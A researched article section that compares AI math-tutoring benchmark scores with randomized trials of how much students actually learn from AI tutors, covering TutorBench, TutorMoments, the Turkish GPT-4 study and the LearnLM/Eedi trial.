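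Rubrics are easier to apply consistently. On 250 TutorBench examples, the model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human ratings 78% of the time, while the human experts agreed with one another 75% of the time. For KMP-Bench, the grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched human annotators on about 90% of criteria in a sample of 300 replies. These results make it unlikely that the judges often misread the criteria, but they don't measure whether replies that meet the criteria help students. In the fence experiment by Asher and colleagues, learners rated explanations as effective although they did not reliably learn more from them.

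### Solving scores beside tutoring scores

*MathTutorBench* includes a solving test on GSM8K, so a model's solving and tutoring scores can be compared directly. For the tutoring tasks, a short prompt is an instruction to respond as an experienced teacher, and a more detailed one lists desirable behaviours such as asking guiding questions.

| Model | Problems solved | Win rate, short prompt | Win rate, detailed prompt |
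| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (for tutoring) | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (for solving) | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM (for tutoring) | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| ScienceTutor (for tutoring) | 62% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |

The table only weakly supports Macina and colleagues' conclusion that subject expertise and teaching skill appear to form a trade-off. Across the eight models, solving and tutoring are practically uncorrelated (−0.06 with the short prompt and 0.09 with the detailed one). Without Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlations rise to 0.33 and 0.58, so better solvers tend to be better tutors. Comparing that model with SocraticLM, which its developers made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on tutoring dialogues, gives better evidence for a trade-off.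 SocraticLM's win rate is 33 points higher, but the share of problems it solves is 15 points lower.

The bottom row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the scorer. Llama 3.2 3B gets two out of five school word problems wrong, yet its replies beat the human teachers' 64% of the time, level with the best solver's. It may be good at asking students to check their work, which takes little mathematics. But a weak solver will sometimes ask a student to recheck a correct step, and a scorer that mainly rewards the form of a reply won't penalize that enough.

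A model that can solve a problem on its own may also fail to solve it in a conversation. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of the problems alone, but only 19% after a dialogue in which a student had proposed a wrong answer. GPT-4o solved 84% after the same kind of dialogue. The other Llama models did even worse than the 70B, so part of the failure may come from how Llama models format answers.

KMP-Bench offers the cleanest comparison, between two models of the same size from the same family. Qwen2.5-72B is a general model, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B has extra training in mathematics. At the end of a series of increasingly hard problems, the general model solved 82% and the math model 83%. In tutoring, the general model won 58% of comparisons with the reference replies and the math model won 31%. Among the 7-billion-parameter versions, the math model was 5 points better at solving and 31 points worse at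 tutoring. Training a model narrowly to solve problems apparently does little to improve its tutoring and may make it worse.

This harm is partly reversible. Shi and colleagues trained the base version of the smaller math model on 150,000 tutoring dialogues, mixed with ordinary conversations. The resulting model won 37% of comparisons, up from 24% for the standard math version, and solved slightly more problems. This is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between solving and tutoring, although it would have helped that the training and test dialogues were produced in much the same way. The general 7-billion-parameter model won 55% without this training. Across the ten models with both scores, the correlation between solving and tutoring is about 0.39.

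Those models are old, and only TutorBench has a long enough record to show how tutoring scores changed as models got better at solving problems. At its launch in 2025, the best score was 55.7%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *TutorBench* in late November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in third place. The leaderboard doesn't include the newest models, but it does include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which earned 74% on the 2026 USAMO proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 25% on the previous year's. On TutorBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, almost 3 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 also scored below GPT-5. At least for these models, large improvements in mathematics did not bring better tutoring scores.

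The absolute scores understate how well models would do in everyday tutoring, because Srinivasa and colleagues kept an example only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. A score of 56% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails at almost half of what ordinary students need. The differences between skills are more informative. In the 2025 tests, models averaged 54% at giving hints, 52% at assessing work, and 47% at adapting an explanation to a student's confusion. They met only 33% of the criteria that required an example or analogy, which is a standard way to help a beginner.

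### Deciding when to help

A hint that helps one student can spoil the problem for another who was about to solve it, a tension known as the assistance dilemma. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests whether a model can tell these situations apart. Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe the full method in their paper *When Help is Unhelpful*.

The data are 462 transcripts of real online tutoring sessions, nearly all in mathematics, with American students in grades 2 to 7. The tutors were trained volunteers and college students. A typical session lasted 54 minutes and contained 384 turns. Twenty-seven experienced math teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked moments when the tutor scaffolded or pushed for rigor, or should have. Pushing for rigor means making the student think harder, for example by asking why a correct answer works.

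In one session, a tutor asks what 4/4 means and the student only repeats "four fourths". The student needed scaffolding here. The tutor stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1, then asked about 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. A model that took over at the same point asked the student to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces and say what you have if you have all four. At another point, the student was starting a new problem and said they didn't need help. A teacher noted that this was a chance to push for rigor, but the tutor walked the student through every step.

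Several teachers described each moment in their own words, and a language model converted the descriptions into labels. When more than one teacher gave a view, they all agreed on whether scaffolding was appropriate in 68% of cases, and on whether rigor was appropriate in 63%. Each label was based on the majority view. This produced 738 labeled moments for scaffolding and 260 for rigor, and the test uses 260 of each.

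For each moment, the model under test reads the transcript up to that point and takes over as tutor. It writes three messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes two replies as the student. Claude Opus 4.8 then describes what the tutor did and labels it, and the program computes three scores:

- apt scaffolding, the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolds without helping too much
- apt rigor, the share of rigor moments in which the tutor pushes for harder thinking without helping too much
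- avoiding too much help, the share of all moments in which the tutor doesn't over-scaffold

Each model ran with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The "evaluation-aware" prompt explained how scaffolding, over-scaffolding and rigor differ, and when scaffolding or rigor is appropriate. The table shows the plain-prompt score first, then the evaluation-aware score.

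| Tutor | Apt scaffolding | Apt rigor | Avoiding too much help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 → 0.858 | 0.208 → 0.831 | 0.462 → 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 → 0.831 | 0.085 → 0.792 | 0.437 → 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 → 0.896 | 0.223 → 0.712 | 0.546 → 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.646 | 0.598 → 0.817 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.269 → 0.773 | 0.046 → 0.531 | 0.173 → 0.665 |
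| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 → 0.712 | 0.088 → 0.492 | 0.379 → 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.181 → 0.738 | 0.023 → 0.404 | 0.188 → 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

With the plain prompt, every model usually missed the chance to push for rigor. GPT-5.5, which earned 98% on the 2026 USAMO, pushed for it appropriately in fewer than one in twenty of these moments. DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 61% on that exam but outscored GPT-5.5 on all three plain-prompt scores. With the evaluation-aware prompt, GPT-5.5 moved slightly ahead. Among models from the same developer, the stronger one usually did better, so general ability seems to help. But in most cases, a paragraph of instructions changed the scores more than the choice of model did.

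Students who type "help me with this" won't supply that paragraph, but a school or software company could, so the evaluation-aware scores are a fair guide to how a carefully designed product would perform. They also somewhat overstate tutoring ability, because the prompt describes almost exactly what the scorer looks for.

The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test concentrates on the original tutors' lapses. Another human tutor of equal skill would probably also have outscored them at those moments. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that models tutor better than people, and Ai2 explicitly doesn't claim this.

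The student was also simulated, by a model that could read what the real student had gone on to say. Even so, the simulated students learned unnaturally easily in trial runs. A real nine-year-old asked to justify an answer may shrug, and three messages to a cooperative student don't show how a tutor would respond.

The scorer's F1 against the teachers' descriptions was 0.93 for detecting scaffolding, 0.70 for over-scaffolding and 0.64 for rigor. It found only 55% of the pushes for rigor that teachers had described, so the rigor scores are probably too low for both models and people. The scorer was Claude Opus 4.8, which also had the highest rigor score as a tutor. Bias toward its own style might have contributed to that result.

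A tutor can get high marks for both scaffolding and rigor without telling the situations apart. Neither score penalizes the other move, so a tutor that always gave a small hint and then asked for an explanation would do well everywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare the mix of moves a tutor makes in the two kinds of moment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ/sᵢ).

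Here rᵢ is the share of move i among the tutor's moves in rigor moments, and sᵢ is its share in scaffolding moments. D is 0 when the mix of moves is the same in both. Suppose a tutor has only two moves, one of which is letting the student work alone. If that move makes up 30% of its moves in rigor moments and 10% in scaffolding moments, D is 0.3 log 3 + 0.7 log(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15.

Human tutors scored 0.18 on this measure. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 with the plain prompt, so it behaved almost identically in both situations. The evaluation-aware prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.13 to 0.35. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 0.18 while its rigor score quadrupled, so it had apparently become more demanding in general without distinguishing the two situations any better. When models pushed for rigor, they mostly asked students to justify their answers. Human tutors used a wider range of moves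 and were more likely to step back and let the student work.

Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for always rewarding one side of this choice, either withholding the answer or offering scaffolding. The criticism fits *MathTutorBench* well, because its training pairs rank a teacher's question above the written-out solution. A direct explanation would therefore tend to score lower even when a student has been stuck for twenty minutes. The criticism also fits the BEA labels to some extent, because the definitions that Roh and Bang gave their grader list a reply that "simply reveals the final answer" as an example of a "no" for the next step.

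A benchmark that scores a single reply can be unfair to a tutor that spreads its help over several. Srinivasa and colleagues used TutorBench to test ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to guide students with questions. It scored 47%, while GPT-5 without it scored 55%. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and then asked whether the student wanted to continue, and the rubric gave no credit for what it might have explained next. Some of its complete replies were also worse, and in one case it told a student that a faulty solution was solid.

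### What ratings close to an expert's establish

Some evidence suggests that models are already near the level of good human tutors. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analyzed 2,444 of the labelled replies from the BEA data. They scored each reply out of 8 by giving 2 points for "yes", 1 for "to some extent" and 0 for "no" on each of the four questions. They then compared each reply's score with the average for its dialogue, which removes differences in difficulty between dialogues.

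Expert tutors scored well above average and novices well below. The larger models came close to the experts, while Phi-3, a small one, scored about the same as the novices. Mistral 7B, another small model, did well on all four questions, so size wasn't decisive. GPT-4, though much better at solving problems, was weaker at making the next step clear, where the human experts had their greatest advantage.

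This comparison is fairer to the human tutors than the one in *TutorMoments*, since nobody selected the dialogues because the tutors had failed in them. People assigned the labels, so it also avoids the problems of an automatic grader. It is good evidence that a large model can usually respond to a math mistake the way trained annotators expect a tutor to.

But the scale does little to distinguish an excellent tutor from a competent one when most replies get full marks on a question. In the larger part of the BEA data, 78% of all replies got a "yes" for identifying the mistake. An expert who sees exactly what a student misunderstood gets the same 2 points on that question as a model that only flags an error in the last step.

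Abdulsalam and Aroyehun also found that the models' replies were longer, more polite and harder to read than the experts', and less often asked students to explain their reasoning or check their accuracy. Replies that made these requests tended to get higher ratings, while more polite replies tended to get slightly lower ones. The automatic classifier that identified these features was unreliable at detecting requests to check accuracy, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Readability had no detectable relationship with the ratings. The annotators are adults who can follow a dense paragraph, but a struggling ten-year-old may not be able to. A reply that identifies the mistake, locates it, offers a hint and sets a next step gets all 8 points even if the student gives up after the first sentence.

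## Whether students learn more

If a chatbot helps a student reach the answer 6 to the problem about Beth's cookies, that answer shows only what the two can do together. The student may not be able to work out alone, a week later, how many cookies each of 12 people gets from five trays of three dozen. To measure learning, researchers therefore test students without the tutor. A test right after the lesson is better evidence than a practice score, and a test days or weeks later is better still, because people can follow a method for ten minutes and then forget it.

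Accuracy scores and ratings of tutors' replies also need checking against such tests, because these measures matter to a teacher only as far as they predict what students can later do on their own.

### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to a practice problem. The team randomly assigned whole classes to practise with one of the chatbots or with only their notes and textbook.

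The first chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student, but also to do what the student asked. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who typed "What is the answer?" would usually get a full solution.

The second chatbot, GPT Tutor, had instructions to give hints but never the whole solution. Those instructions also contained the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps to reach it, and teachers' advice on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3.

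| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the two chatbots are the textbook group's averages plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.)

Compared with using a textbook, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores might have chosen either chatbot over the textbook.

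The students couldn't tell how much they had learned either. Those who used GPT Base didn't think it had reduced their learning, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam. The adults in Asher and colleagues' fence experiment had a similar illusion.

### Errors or dependence

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It made a logical error in 42% of its responses and an arithmetic error in 8%. The errors might have misled students, or students might have copied the answers and missed the practice.

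To separate these explanations, the team checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base had often been wrong on the matching practice problem. Let L and A be the shares of its responses to a practice problem that contained logical and arithmetic errors. The estimated effects of having GPT Base, on a scale from 0 to 1, were

change in practice score = 0.362 − 0.448L − 0.492A

change in exam score = −0.035 − 0.029L − 0.099A.

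With the average error rates, L = 0.42 and A = 0.08, these give +0.134 for practice and −0.055 for the exam, close to the overall results. With no errors, they give +0.362 and −0.035. On these estimates, a perfectly accurate GPT Base would have raised practice scores more than twice as much, but nearly two thirds of the loss on the exam would have remained.

The exam estimates are imprecise, though. The −0.035 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval for the effect of logical errors runs from about −0.11 to +0.05, so bad reasoning could still do sizeable harm. The estimate for arithmetic errors is larger and marginally significant, which suggests some mistakes carried over to the exam.

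The chat records are better evidence that students depended on GPT Base. Students most often just asked it for the answer. Its arithmetic errors also hurt their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although arithmetic should be easier for students to check. Many students were probably copying its answers without following the steps.

A current model would get nearly all of these problems right. That would remove the harm from errors but make copying more rewarding. If dependence was the main cause, higher accuracy alone wouldn't have fixed it.

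### When a person checks every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the math platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a language model that Google trained further for teaching. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, Eedi provided help and asked the same question again. A student who was still wrong got up to two attempts at a similar question. The next unit began with a new question on a related topic, which the student answered without help.

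The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to live chat. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, who could approve, edit or replace each message before the student saw it.

| Help | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
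| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Students with human tutors did better than students with written hints by about 26 percentage points on the second try, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit. Much of the advantage of live help disappeared when students had to work alone. This is a good reason to distrust measures of assisted performance, even when the tutor is a person.

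LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit attracted attention, but its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, so the lead is likely but far from certain. The new question came straight after the previous unit, and the trial had no later test. Eedi itself calls this outcome "short-term transfer".

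Both groups had a qualified, experienced teacher, so the trial compared a teacher using a model with a teacher working alone. Tutors approved 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes and edited or rewrote the other 926. In 44% of those edits, or about one in nine of all drafts, they adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood or lost patience. Without a tutor, students would have received those messages unchanged, and some might have given up.

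The tutors' experience with LearnLM could have shifted the comparison in either direction. Some reported learning new ways of questioning from it, and if they used these in sessions without the model, the trial understates its benefit. But one tutor admitted being disappointed when a session came without the model's suggestions. If other tutors felt the same way and put less effort into those sessions, the trial overstates the benefit.

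The researchers found only five factual errors, or about 0.1% of the drafts. But they looked only at messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any error that a tutor approved. LearnLM also had an easier task than most chatbots because the platform gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. Providing this kind of diagnosis also improved replies in Daheim and colleagues' study.

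This makes the trial good evidence for a product in which teachers prepare the mathematics and check the conversation, but weak evidence about what a student would learn from the same model alone. LearnLM was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not among the strongest problem solvers even in 2025, so the result suggests that a tutor with this support doesn't need top benchmark scores.

### Human tutors at an English college

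Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge compared an AI tutor with a human one in a study published in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* in November 2026. Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on difficult math questions with a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. Downes (2026) notes in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* that the study focuses on the students' effort.

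According to *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua report on the Chinese news site 东方财富网, the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups, and everyone worked for two 20-minute rounds. Both kinds of tutor gave hints but not the answers. The researchers analyzed 149 students' answers and 154 questionnaires.

Students with a human tutor solved the most problems, and their difficulty ratings fell the most between the rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a human tutor. Afterwards, 5.8% of the human-tutored group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the search engine group. If the groups were about equal in size, these are roughly 3, 10 and 16 students.

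More effort isn't necessarily a bad sign, since difficult practice often improves memory. Ennion suggests that the AI tutor helped students persist, while the teacher was better at noticing and adapting to confusion and frustration. But the students solved these problems with their tutors' help, so the result shows which kind of help was more effective at the time. In the Turkish school, the group that solved the most practice problems did no better on the exam than the textbook group.

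The teacher's skill may also matter. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), an account of the project, mentions a grant that helped pay for "a human teacher". If one person did all the tutoring, a different teacher might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organization, also announced its own study on December 1, 2026. The summary, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, describes AI teaching as "fast and largely accurate, but less effective" than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Critics of accuracy scores would predict this combination of mostly correct mathematics and less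 effective teaching.

### Help after a mistake

A fairer test of a model's explanations would give every student the same lessons, problems and worked solutions, but give only some students the model. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Their platform, NUMI, has short videos, practice questions, immediate feedback and worked solutions. Half of the experimental conditions also included a chatbot that guides students and avoids giving them the answer.

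The team also varied what students had to do before moving on. Under the "mastery" rule, they had to watch at least a minute of the video and get three questions in a row right. Other students only had to attempt one question. The mastery rule was meant to give students a reason to learn the method, since a student who got an answer from the chatbot would still have to solve the next question.

The rule made students practise more. On the first exercise, they attempted 4.6 more questions and got 1.2 more right, so only about a quarter of the extra attempts succeeded. The share of students who got three in a row right rose by 28.7 percentage points. But the mastery rule alone produced no clear gain on an unaided test a week later. As with the practice scores in Turkey, students improved much more during practice than in what they could do afterwards.

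Students with the chatbot worked more slowly but were more often right. They completed about one question fewer on the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on each. The clearest effect came after mistakes, when they were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. Recovering took them longer, which fits with the chatbot leading them through the steps instead of letting them guess again.

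On the delayed-test question that matched their first exercise, students who had both the chatbot and the mastery rule scored about 3 percentage points higher than students who had only the mastery rule. On the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, the two groups scored essentially the same. If the chatbot group had simply been better at math, they would probably have scored higher on both questions.

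Three points is about one extra right answer in a class of 33. The effect was marginally significant, and it was the strongest result among several exercises and conditions, so some of it could be due to chance. Still, it was roughly as large as the effect of practising the topic at all. In an interview that FutureEd published, Oreopoulos described "at least some hints that it has some positive value" compared with no AI.

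GPT Tutor also withheld answers but did not improve exam scores, which is puzzling. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Turkish students may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give them the answer. The chat records don't fit this explanation well, since students sent GPT Tutor more messages than GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it. GPT Tutor's hints, which could include the next step, may instead have left students too little to do. NUMI's mastery rule required its students to show three times that they could solve the whole problem.

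Chalkbeat points out that NUMI's chatbot appeared without students asking for it, unlike Khan Academy's Khanmigo, and that students spend most of their time outside such controlled settings. At home, they could ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

### Other reasons that learning rises or falls

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a less encouraging experiment at the University of Maryland. In the fall of 2025, before the university gave its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes. The other 15 taught the same courses without it. The courses included English, math, biology and social science. Students in the classes with the assistant were less engaged and got lower grades.

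Random assignment makes it unlikely that weaker students explain the lower grades, although with only 30 professors, one or two unusual classes could affect the average. The grades could have been lower even if all the assistant's explanations were sound and clear. Students may have paid less attention because they expected to ask the assistant later, or they may have used it to finish work they would otherwise have learned from.

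FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes another randomized trial, in which students felt less motivated if their teachers had access to an AI teaching assistant. Students whose teachers had been weaker before the experiment also scored lower on standardized final exams.

A trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during a session, had nearly the opposite result. Wang and colleagues found in 2025, as Oreopoulos and colleagues recount, that students were more likely to master a topic if their tutor had this tool, and the gains were especially large for students of lower-rated tutors. Those tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. An assistant can therefore help or harm a weak teacher's students, depending on how the teacher uses it.

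Low use is a different problem, because it can hide the effect of a good tutor. In a trial that counts every student who was offered a tool,

average effect = share of students who use it × effect on those who do,

assuming that it has no effect on the rest. Barshay describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as recommended. If a tutor raised those students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect in education, the average would rise by only 0.015, and nearly any trial would report that the tutor didn't work.

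When a study compares a tool's regular users with other students, the tool's effect is hard to separate from differences between the two groups. Goblins, an AI tutor for middle-school math, was available to 6,000 students in Arizona. Half of them, an unusually high share, solved at least two problems a week with it. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may also have been more motivated, so the study can't show whether Goblins' explanations raised their scores.

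Students sometimes learn more when they can use AI freely. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) tested 334 university students, some with only a textbook and others with an AI tutor as well. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations.

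These students were older than those in Turkey and used newer AI, but the task may matter more. Someone reading about an unfamiliar topic can learn from a chatbot's answers, but someone practising how to find the equation of a line learns mainly by finding it, and loses that practice if a chatbot supplies the equation. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain they found to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. A positive result can therefore come from how students used their time, without any improvement in the explanations they read.

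### Whether benchmark scores predict learning

None of these trials compared students who used models with different benchmark scores. They compared AI with no AI, with a human tutor, or with the same AI under other rules, so they can't show whether a model that scores 95% on a benchmark teaches more than one that scores 85%, or whether a tutoring score would predict learning better. The closest evidence is the comparison of easy and hard problems for GPT Base, where accuracy mattered a great deal for practice and perhaps only a little for the exam. The experiments with planted errors varied accuracy directly, but the errors were much more frequent than a good current model's.

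The Turkish experiment also changed two things at once. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solution and in giving only hints, so the difference between their exam results could come from either. A better design would fill in the two empty cells here:

| | Gives the answer on request | Gives only hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works out the solution itself | GPT Base | – |
| Receives a correct solution | – | GPT Tutor |

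If students in the bottom row did better on a delayed test than those in the top row, that would show accuracy matters for learning. If students in the right-hand column did better than those in the left, that would show the style of help matters. A fifth group without AI would show whether any of the four kinds of AI help worked better than ordinary practice.

To find out whether benchmarks predict learning, researchers would then need to vary the model and keep the lessons, instructions and time the same. They would randomly assign students to the models, record how much each student used the tutor, and test everyone without it at least a week later. They could fit an equation such as

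average delayed-test score = a + b × accuracy + c × tutoring score,

with one point for each model. A large b and a c near zero would support the view that accuracy is an adequate proxy. The opposite pattern would favour tutoring benchmarks, and if both were near zero, neither kind of score would be much use for choosing a tutor.

Such a trial would have to be big, because two decent models probably differ less from each other than AI differs from no AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two models at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

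students per model = 16(1 − R²)/d²,

where R² is the share of the variation in test scores that earlier grades and other background information explain. Taking R² as 0.39, about what Bastani and colleagues found for their exam, and d as 0.1, the answer is about 980 students. Eight models would need about 7,800, somewhat more than the NUMI experiment had. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise the number further. And with only eight models, the correlation between a benchmark and learning would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

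The platform could pick a model at random for each session, as in the LearnLM trial, and record whether the student solved the first question of the next unit. This would require fewer students, but it would miss lasting effects because researchers couldn't attribute a good final exam score to any one model if the student had used all eight by the end of term.

Researchers could also use the data that Bastani and colleagues kept, which includes the students' messages, GPT-4's replies and the exam results. They could score the replies with a tutoring rubric and check whether students who got better replies to a practice problem did better on the matching exam problem. This would only show a correlation, because students influence the replies they get. A student who shows half a solution gives a tutor much more information than one who types "What is the answer?"
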